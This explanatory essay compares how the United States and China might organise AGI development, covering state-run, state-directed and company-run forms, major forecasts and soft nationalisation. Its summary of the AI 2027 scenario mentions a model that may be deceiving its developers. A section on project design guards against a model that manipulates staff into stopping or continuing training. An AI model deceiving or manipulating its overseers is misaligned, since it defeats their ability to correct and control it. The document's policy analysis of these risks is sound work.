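# How Rival States Might Organise National AGI Agencies

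## What a national AGI agency would be and who builds frontier AI now

A national AGI agency is a government body tasked with developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or directing the organisations that develop it. AGI means an AI system that can do essentially all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. At the end of 2026, neither the United States nor China has a publicly known agency of this kind. Companies build the most capable AI systems in both countries, while the two governments regulate, test and sometimes obstruct the work. Forecasters, officials and campaigners disagree about whether this will last, partly because they use the same words for different arrangements.

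AGI has no agreed threshold. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes cost in its definition, requiring a system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. A system that matched people at everything but cost more to run would be AGI in the ordinary sense but would not meet Forethought's definition. Official US terminology is a worse guide, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. A US office with "Super Intelligence" in its name is therefore no evidence that the office works on AGI.

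Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a developer is the organisation that trains one. Training takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and it has two stages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and needs a great deal of compute, while post-training refines how the model performs particular tasks. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the system. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that no owner, public or private, can withdraw the system.

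### Four questions about control

Names being a poor guide, it helps to ask four questions of any arrangement for building AGI.

Ownership of the compute and the weights matters because an owner can run the system, copy it or shut other people out. They may have different owners, as when a developer trains its own model on rented chips.

Who sets the research plan? Somebody decides which model to train next and which abilities to pursue.

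A government that funds a whole training run has far more influence over the developer than a government that is one customer among thousands.

The power to stop a training run is separate from the power to stop a release. Stopping a training run prevents the system from existing, while stopping a release keeps a finished system from the public but still lets the developer use it internally.

Development is state-run when the government owns or commands the developer and decides what it trains and who may use the result. An example from outside AI is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the US federal corporation that owns dams and power stations. A private developer might have taken its place. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Henry Ford bid in 1921 to buy the government's factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River and lease the dam there. Congress turned him down,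 and the TVA came later.

Development is state-directed when private developers do the work but the government can set their priorities through contracts, orders or licences. Fighter aircraft are developed this way. Lockheed Martin designs and builds the F-35, but the Pentagon set the requirements, governments pay for the programme, and the US government decides which foreign air forces may buy the plane.

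In company-run AI development, private developers decide what to build, while the government buys, tests and regulates. Airliner development works similarly. Boeing decides whether to develop a new airliner and finds the money, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify the aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it.

The airliner case shows that a government can veto a release without directing development. Control of the research plan separates a company-run system from a state-directed one. If the aviation regulator began telling Boeing which aircraft to design next as a condition of certification, the government would be directing development through the licence, even though Boeing still owned the factory. The system would become state-run if the government took ownership or outright command.

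A country's form of control also doesn't determine whether it has an agency. State-run development needs a body to run it. State-directed development can have a single directing office, which would count as a national AGI agency, or it can grow out of separate contracts and orders from departments that don't report to a common head. Many government bodies concerned with AI neither run nor direct its development. The US centre that assesses new models tests systems that companies have built, on a budget that AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts at $10 million a year. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, coordinates policy and, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, will not be a research laboratory.

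### The grid

With three possible forms in each country there are nine combinations.

| | China state-run | China state-directed | China company-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US state-run** | Two state-run programmes | Unlike forms | Unlike forms |
| **US state-directed** | Unlike forms | Governments take control of private developers step by step | Unlike forms |
| **US company-run** | Unlike forms | Unlike forms | Companies stay in charge in both countries |

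Three of the five main views about the future lie on the diagonal, where the rivals end up alike. In the top left corner, each government builds its own programme because it fears the other's. In the bottom right corner, private developers keep deciding what to build. In the centre, each government gains control over private developers through many separate measures without taking ownership, a process known as soft nationalisation. This process starts in the bottom right corner and could stop anywhere between there and the centre.

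The fourth view, that the rivals will organise differently, covers all six remaining cells, so it is of little use unless its proponents specify which one. Divergence includes situations as different as a company-run United States facing a state-directed China and a state-run American project facing Chinese companies that choose their own models.

In the fifth view, a shared project, several states sponsor and oversee one development effort. It falls outside the grid because the answer to the four questions is no longer a single government or company. In Forethought's proposal, for instance, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, but the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. China is not among the proposed founding members, though the proposal would encourage it to join. If China stayed out and kept developing frontier AI, the grid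 would still apply to Chinese development.

### Who builds frontier AI at the end of 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The Chinese field is still growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry had started building their own models.

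American models are ahead. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best public Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Estimates of the Chinese lag range from about three to nine months. Chinese models had lost some ground when the index recently changed its methods, so the 18-point gap is less reliable than the ranking.

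In the United States, the answer to the first three questions is still companies. They hold the weights and choose what to train. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model for six weeks this autumn, according to an Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and the company made that decision itself. It has also sought money from private investors, filing confidentially in June for a stock market listing. That month Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits, but it wouldn't by itself give it control of the weights or the research plan.

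The fourth question is harder because practice diverged from written policy within ten days. Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the security finding behind the order but said the company would comply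 by withdrawing both models from everyone. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explained. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after adding a filter against the reported weakness, but restored Mythos 5 only for vetted American organisations.

So the US government can use an export law to stop a release within hours. It did not tell Anthropic what to train, and nothing in the episode shows that it could have stopped a training run. Congress may give the government's power over releases a firmer legal basis. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before deployment for a 30-day review, which could be extended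 by another 30 days. Even if the bill passed, the United States would look more like the airliner case than the fighter case.

Beijing has more formal powers. The US government-funded broadcaster VOA reported in October that Chinese providers may have to undergo security assessments, register their algorithms, remove prohibited content and correct faults on instruction. The Ministry of Commerce has also drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, under which models that officials deem "world-leading" could face limits on use abroad. Companies have already adjusted, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. This comes close to the state shaping what developers build, but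 American companies have also been restricting their most cyber-capable models, so it is weaker evidence of state direction than it looks.

In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) lists "state-controlled" among the labels that observers often attach to Chinese AI. The label fits the rules on content and release better than it fits the choice of which model to train next. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that outsiders habitually mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for actual capabilities. Policy documents that state an ambition to steer companies may likewise overstate Beijing's control over them. On the available evidence, China belongs in the company-run category, as the United States does, but is closer to state-directed.

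China's case is complicated because some of the computing power its developers use is outside the country and under foreign control. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, many Chinese developers rented computing power abroad, especially in South-east Asia, after Washington restricted chip sales. A US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires certain overseas data centres to obtain a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, so for now an office of the US Commerce Department can stop some Chinese training runs. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that if the company lost all its overseas compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Other developers are less exposed, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei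 on systems that use Chinese chips.

### Forecasts and recommendations

Claiming that states will build national AGI agencies requires different evidence from claiming that they should. A forecast depends on what governments want, what they can do and what might push them to act, and events can prove it wrong. A recommendation depends on values and a comparison of outcomes, and it can be sound even if no government adopts it.

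Much of the writing on this subject is about what governments should do rather than what they are likely to do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for public ownership, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it. Counting such essays would measure opinion among commentators, not the likelihood of nationalisation. The R Street essay observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for far-reaching political control. If that is right, such demands don't help predict whether control will follow.

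Some works make both forecasts and recommendations, and the two need to be kept apart. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight, and have seen no credible account of how today's light regulation could stay stable in the long run. This forecast counts against the company-run corner of the grid. But they also advise against a US national project, because they think it carries a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and they prefer an internationally coordinated halt.

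Forethought's note, by contrast, tentatively recommends an international project. According to the note, such a project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to start improving itself at explosive speed. But it forecasts that they are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet, which would make the recommended project less likely.

Advice from people with power over the outcome is a partial exception, because it shows what they would accept. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government should have authority to block training runs as well as releases. His recommendation is modest evidence that one leading developer would not fight such a law. It is less clear that Congress wants to pass one. Axios counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

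## The view that rivalry leads to two state-run programmes

On this view, the United States and China will each end up running its own AGI programme because each fears what the other might build. Its supporters usually have the atomic bomb in mind, which the US government developed through the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. The argument has four premises:

1. AGI, or the more capable systems that would soon follow it, would decide the balance of power between states.
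2. Private companies cannot keep such systems from foreign spies.
3. No government leaves a weapon this important in private hands.
4. If one government takes charge of its developers, the other has to do the same or risk defeat.

Together these imply that companies will stay in charge only until officials realise what the companies are building.

The forecast requires only that leaders in Washington and Beijing believe AGI is decisive in war, whether or not it is. Forethought guesses that American leaders will see AI as something on the scale of electricity, in which case the argument would fail at its first step.

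The claim about spies has better support. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND Corporation study which found that stopping a well-resourced state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. But a government can vet a company's staff and guard its data centres without deciding which models it builds. The threat of spying therefore supports government protection of private developers, while the case for government control depends on the claim about weapons.

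Two national AGI programmes could compete without either government running a laboratory. Governments leave the design and manufacture of many important weapons, including the F-35 fighter, to private firms. If AGI followed that pattern, private firms would develop it under state direction.

### Two forecasts and how they stand

The best-known forecast of a government project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The essay's chapter *IV. The Project* predicts "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is about what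 will happen, whether or not it is good. He also argues that a government project is the only sane option, but the prediction can be tested separately from that recommendation.

Aschenbrenner expects a state-run AGI programme to come about much as the American response to Covid-19 did. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the epidemic seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. With AI, he expects each jump in capability to convince more scientists and officials that AGI is close. Then something frightens them, perhaps an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon or the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the American laboratories. He forecasts that around 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress will start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. In his scenario, Congress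 then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers, though he allows that it might. His main guess is a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. That would be a state-directed project. Yet Situational Awareness also puts the government in charge and calls the venture functionally a project of the national security state, which sounds state-run. The forecast is so loose that anything from a very large defence contract to a federal laboratory could fit it.

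Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so at the end of 2026 it is too early to judge. No such project is publicly under way. Some of the early signs have appeared, though not quite in the form he expected. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, describes the heads of the leading developers warning of catastrophic risk, but they are calling for a slowdown and regulation, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to join a crash programme. Baird finds Congress and the president far from a consensus on the government's role, and she recommends a bipartisan commission to work one out.

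AI has become a political issue, but Congress doesn't seem about to appropriate trillions for a government laboratory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll after the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The Democrats, who won both houses, are promising investigations of technology companies. The House may not even get a special committee on AI, because some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

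A spy scandal this autumn partly tested the idea that Chinese infiltration could set off a government project. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. According to Lau and colleagues, the scandal led to a push in Congress for investigations and stricter controls on chip exports. The test was partial because the reports concern chips, not stolen model weights, and a theft from OpenAI or Anthropic might provoke a stronger response.

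The executive branch showed that it can act abruptly when it issued its June order against Anthropic's models. The order led Rasser (2026) to argue for a middle option in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. But the executive branch did not use the order to try to take over development.

Aschenbrenner says little about how China would organise its own project. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe how it might do so in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario told month by month that they offered as their best guess at how AGI might arrive. They don't recommend the choices that the governments in it make.

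In the scenario, China moves first. In mid-2026 its leader, who had resisted a big push on AI, commits to one and makes Chinese AI companies share information. Over the following year the country's best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, and pool their algorithms, data and compute. The government builds a secure Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of new chips there.

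The American government moves more slowly. In February 2027 somebody in the administration suggests nationalising OpenBrain, the fictional company in the lead. The president's advisers warn that this would ruin what makes the company productive, and he settles for tougher security terms in its defence contract. Chinese spies then steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The government responds by placing military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and launching cyberattacks on the Chinese project. In October, after a leak reveals that the newest model may be deceiving its developers, a joint committee of company managers and government officials takes over supervision. The story then splits according to whether the committee slows down. If it does, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and transfer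 most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

Even here, only China's programme is state-run. OpenBrain keeps its managers and shares control with officials, so the American programme lies somewhere between state-directed and state-run.

China is also behind the scenario's timetable. Its developers should be merging by now, but they are still competing with one another, and new companies are joining them. A state programme could have started in secret, though it would be hard to divert most of the country's new chips without other developers noticing. Moreover, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, describes the release of open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. A government that thought of its best models as weapons would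 be unlikely to give them away. It might give away older models and keep the best, and Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest flagship would fit that pattern. But Beijing's draft export ban is a simpler explanation for Alibaba's decision.

### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like program"

A recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did more than either forecast to make the idea respectable. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, made 32 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. The first of the ten was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

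The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is much stricter than the first, because a system as good as a competent professional at everything would be AGI in the ordinary sense but would not meet it.

Two measures accompanied the proposal. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which moves orders for them to the front of a supplier's queue. Neither measure would create an agency, appoint a head or transfer ownership. Taken literally, the proposal was for state-directed development with a very large budget, and the wartime comparison conveyed urgency more than a form of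 organisation.

All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which shows bipartisan support for the whole document but not necessarily equal support for each item. *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, an essay by a freelance journalist, objected that the call rested on "threadbare evidence". Congress did not have to respond, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that the Commission's proposals often lead to no action.

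A year later the Commission had dropped the idea, at least in public. The first recommendation in the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* is a new "economic statecraft" body to enforce export controls and sanctions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* sets a national technology goal for quantum instead, "Quantum First" by 2030. It also proposes a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run. On AI, the Commission wanted Chinese customers to rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them. One recommendation on technology competition is classified, so the Commission may have renewed its call for an AGI programme in secret.

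The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* came out on 18 November with 30 recommendations. Its chapters include one on China's use of data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as the report's main themes, while *美國會報告* (2026), from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, mentions chip production, the protection of sensitive data and Taiwan's resilience. Neither account mentions an AGI programme, though neither covers all 30 recommendations.

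Mike Kuiken, one of the 12 commissioners in 2024 and now vice chair, also has different priorities. When the Commission published a separate report on data in August, he called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to the Chinese outlet 观察者网's *刚访华不久* (2026). The Commission was concerned that China systematically collects factory and business data that developers can't scrape from the internet. Such collection involves the state in an input to AI, but it falls well short of the Chinese AGI programme that would justify an American one.

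The Commission's own findings also make the race look less close. In the 2026 report, it judged that China still lags well behind in available computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). A government that believes export controls are working has less reason to take over its own developers.

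### How a centralised project would work inside

Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out in some detail how a single American project under direct government control could be organised. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and takes no position on whether it is likely or desirable.

Putting the researchers at one site rather than several makes them easier to monitor for espionage, which is why Situational Awareness has the core team move to a secure location. It also gives an enemy a single target to bomb. The data centres could be elsewhere, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants them cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch. The president would have the power to halt any training run but would have to give the order to a designated person inside the project.

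Work that does not require access to the models could happen outside the secure core. Hastings-Woodhouse would place a team at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories to develop ways to check whether other countries were complying with an AI treaty. Its members would need less stringent security clearance and could collaborate with foreigners.

The proposals differ on military and civilian control. Aschenbrenner sees the project as part of national defence but suggests that key officials should need Senate confirmation. The Commission assigned the defence secretary to set priorities for supplies and did not name a head. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a civilian board of technical experts refuse a training run, arguing that AGI would have uses far beyond the military.

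An act of Congress would give this board its authority. For appointments, Hastings-Woodhouse looks to the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, where the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. That board can only make recommendations. Hers could say no at four points:

- before pretraining begins
- after pretraining, before post-training
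- before staff start using the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute

At each point the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe. Going ahead would require a supermajority vote. The board would rule only on technical safety, and others would decide what to do with the finished system.

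If a model began behaving dangerously during training, waiting for a board meeting could take too long. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let even junior technical staff halt a run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. They would go through a duty officer who had no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A spy or disgruntled employee could use this power to disrupt the project. To limit the damage, she suggests requiring senior approval for any halt of more than an hour, with longer halts needing approval from increasingly senior people.

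Secrecy between teams creates a similar difficulty. If researchers know only what their own task requires, no single spy can steal everything, but no researcher may see enough to recognise a danger. Aschenbrenner's version of the project would have extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Hastings-Woodhouse puts more emphasis on sharing information. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever training compute increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative. For emergencies, she proposes copying CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

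Governments act on their estimates of a rival's progress, so the unit that tracks the rival matters most for the argument from rivalry. Hastings-Woodhouse would put this unit in the Defense Department and keep it strictly separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress for their own lack of caution. Analysts could follow the electricity use of Chinese data centres and the smuggling of chips. They would also plan for crises, including the theft of model weights, an attempted coup by insiders and a Chinese breakthrough. If the board paused American development because of a severe danger, the plan would be to tell China and open treaty negotiations.

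All this would slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's, so a project that obeyed her rules would probably have to pause, which she thinks it should accept. But a government that had taken over its developers to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board, and Congress could revoke the board's powers as easily as it had granted them.

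### Does the race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They start from a premise of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner an advantage no rival could resist. A state that expected to lose the race would then have reason to attack before its rival finished. Racing would also leave less time to make sure that anyone could control the system. Winning could also go badly, because the few people in command of the system would hold more power than democratic institutions could check.

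They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Which of these applies depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe victory is worth 10 to a government, mutual restraint is worth 5 and a catastrophe is worth −100. If racing has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe and the government is otherwise sure to win, then racing against a rival that holds back is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. This is better than mutual restraint only if *p* is below about 4.5%. At any higher risk, even a selfish government would prefer restraint, provided it could trust its rival.

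Situational Awareness contains a partial answer, although it was published earlier. Aschenbrenner argues that a secure lead makes caution possible, because the leader can use part of that lead to solve safety problems. Without government security, he says, China would steal the model weights and race ahead, and American caution would achieve nothing. The strength of this answer depends on the size of the lead. The lowest estimates put China about three months behind, which isn't long to solve a problem that researchers may not know how to measure.

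The greater difficulty for Katzke and Futerman is trust. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones. Controls built into the chips might solve this. A RAND study she cites estimates that they would take several years to develop, while another proposal estimates that a convincing prototype of one version would take about 18 months of concerted work. Until something like this works, each government has to guess what the other is doing, and two governments that would both prefer restraint could still race.

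*The Manhattan Trap* is mainly advice, and governments sometimes ignore good advice. Still, it shows that the forecast depends on an odd assumption, that leaders will take AI's power seriously enough to seize control of an industry but not take its dangers seriously enough to slow down. The developers now warning Washington want it to take both seriously. A government that did so might take over its developers to restrain them, which would produce a state-run programme without much of a race.

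### Would a rival allow it?

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack by the losing side as one danger among several, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base the whole argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on it. They argue that a state that openly bids for a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans ready in case a nuclear-armed state threatens to strike.

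This is partly a forecast about what rivals would do and partly advice against provoking them. The three oppose an attempt to win outright, but they want governments involved in AI. They recommend, for example, keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and building more chips at home.

The threat might not deter a determined government. Sabotage may only delay a project, especially one with data centres in many places and several copies of its weights. A rival might not know when to strike because it might not know how close the project was to success. Bombing American data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Chinese leaders might prefer to steal the weights and carry on with their own work.

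A private company on the verge of superintelligence would also be a target for sabotage, but declaring a national project announces the state's intent and makes it harder for a rival to believe that the work is commercial. Fear of sabotage is also an argument for more state involvement, since companies cannot defend themselves against a foreign military. Aschenbrenner gives the protection of data centres from attack as one reason for a government project. In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its compute into a guarded zone and cut it off from outside networks.

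The threat of sabotage is a stronger argument against an openly declared programme than against government control in general. A government that wanted control but feared an attack would have good reason to avoid anything that looked like a Manhattan Project. It could leave the companies nominally in charge and gain influence through security rules and contracts.

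## The view that governments take control of private developers step by step

Soft nationalisation entered the debate in 2024 as a response to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. In total nationalisation, a government takes ownership of private companies and runs them. A government pursuing soft nationalisation instead draws on a wide range of policy levers, using as many as its security concerns seem to require, and takes ownership only as a last resort. Proponents forecast that the United States will do this, but say they don't recommend any of the levers.

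On this view, a full takeover is unlikely, partly because American officials credit private competition with the country's lead in AI and would not want to endanger it. A takeover would also be very difficult legally and financially. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories are hard to separate from the rest of their businesses. But the argument depends most on the claim that the government wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from China and have them available for its own use. If so, it can do both without owning a company that also sells chatbots and office software.

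### What the levers control

Proponents list thirteen sets of levers, and most sets range from ordinary regulation to something close to government command. The table sorts the main ones by what they would let the government control.

| Object of control | Lighter levers | Heavier levers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Security clearances for key researchers | Limits on travel and on working for rivals; government employment |
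| Compute | Mandatory reports on chips and large data centres | Permits and caps; central allocation; public ownership of data centres |
| Weights | Security standards and outside audits | Classification; government ownership of the intellectual property |
| Research plans | Reports on large training runs; contracts for particular systems | Approval before large runs; joint management; a merger of laboratories into a federal agency |
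| Release | Early access for government testers | Licences for particular uses; bans on some customers; the government as sole distributor |

Many of these steps have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. During the First World War, the War Industries Board brought businessmen and officials together to manage production. In 2008 the government took control of two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and gained power over their boards and executives. The precedents for the more forceful steps mostly come from wars and financial crises, so they are weaker evidence of what a government would do in calmer times.

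Shareholding can affect every row of the table. A minority stake buys some influence, while a "golden share" lets the government veto major decisions without a majority. Proponents also include majority ownership, which the US government took in General Motors in 2009, and even a complete buyout, which makes their view harder to distinguish from total nationalisation. The lighter measures are also hard to classify, as proponents have conceded, because many industries have government contracts and inspectors without anyone calling them nationalised.

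A government could use every lighter lever in the table and some of the heavier ones, and development would still be company-run as long as developers decided what to train.

### How one step leads to the next

The process starts with a trigger, an event that alarms officials. They choose a lever that addresses the immediate worry and is politically tolerable, and it gives them some control. It may also give them new information, new responsibility or a new dependence on the technology, any of which can lead them to choose a stronger lever the next time they are alarmed.

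The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, forecasts three stages for the United States. The government first learns more about developers' work through reporting and testing. It then requires developers to get its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it integrates developers into its own operations through classified work, military contracts and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs.

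The essay names four triggers that could push Washington towards the last stage. A model might cross a widely recognised danger threshold, or officials might learn of a big jump in capability too late. The armed forces might come to depend on a model and demand guaranteed access to it, or China might make a breakthrough.

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into the control systems of power grids. Something like this has arguably begun to happen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Anthropic claimed in April that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the example, the developer warns the government, and officials ask to test the model before release. This lets them learn for themselves what the model can do, but gives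 them no power over it.

The testers then find that the model can exploit a flaw in grid equipment that only the intelligence agencies know about. They can't describe the flaw to engineers who lack security clearances, so those engineers can't train the model to refuse requests to exploit it. The government therefore requires clearances for everyone working on the model's most dangerous abilities. This gives the government a say in who does that work, and some foreign researchers have to move to other projects.

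Next, the developer decides that the model is ready to sell, but the government's testers disagree. If the developer releases it anyway and someone uses it to black out a city, voters will blame both the developer and the officials who knew of the danger. So the officials seek the power to block release, which would also let them decide which customers get the model.

Even developers disagree about whether governments should go from testing models to blocking their deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal for a federal evaluator that could not block a deployment with Anthropic's proposal for a testing regime, modelled on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse one.

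After all three steps, the developer still chooses what to train. The government might quietly gain control of the research plan next. A company that has spent billions on a model it cannot sell has good reason to ask officials what they would approve before it starts another. The officials may set conditions, and if the military has begun to rely on the company's models, these may include building what the military needs. The government would then be directing development, perhaps without Congress ever having voted for it.

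A step that Washington takes for domestic reasons can also prompt Beijing to tighten control of its own developers. The Cairo Review essay describes Chinese analysts treating the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security. American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised.

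China's government can steer developers through procurement and the supply of compute, as well as through its security reviews and registration rules. The Cairo Review expects it to tighten these controls before it seizes any company, because a takeover could drive away researchers and slow development. Formal nationalisation would be likely only if a developer became both indispensable and unmanageable. The essay therefore concludes that China is further from formal nationalisation than many Americans assume, although its government is closer to steering developers in practice than the US government is.

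### A small office with large contractors

If the United States completed this process, a small federal office could end up directing a few private contractors. The office would employ testers, security officers, contract managers and enough technical experts to judge a research plan. The developers would keep their researchers, data centres and most of their commercial customers. But the office would approve large training runs, decide who could use the most dangerous models, and commission systems the market would not provide.

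The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, works somewhat like this. As the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* explains, DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers serve for three to five years, define research problems and choose companies or universities to solve them. An AGI office would need more power than DARPA, which can decline to fund a project but can't stop a company from pursuing it with private money.

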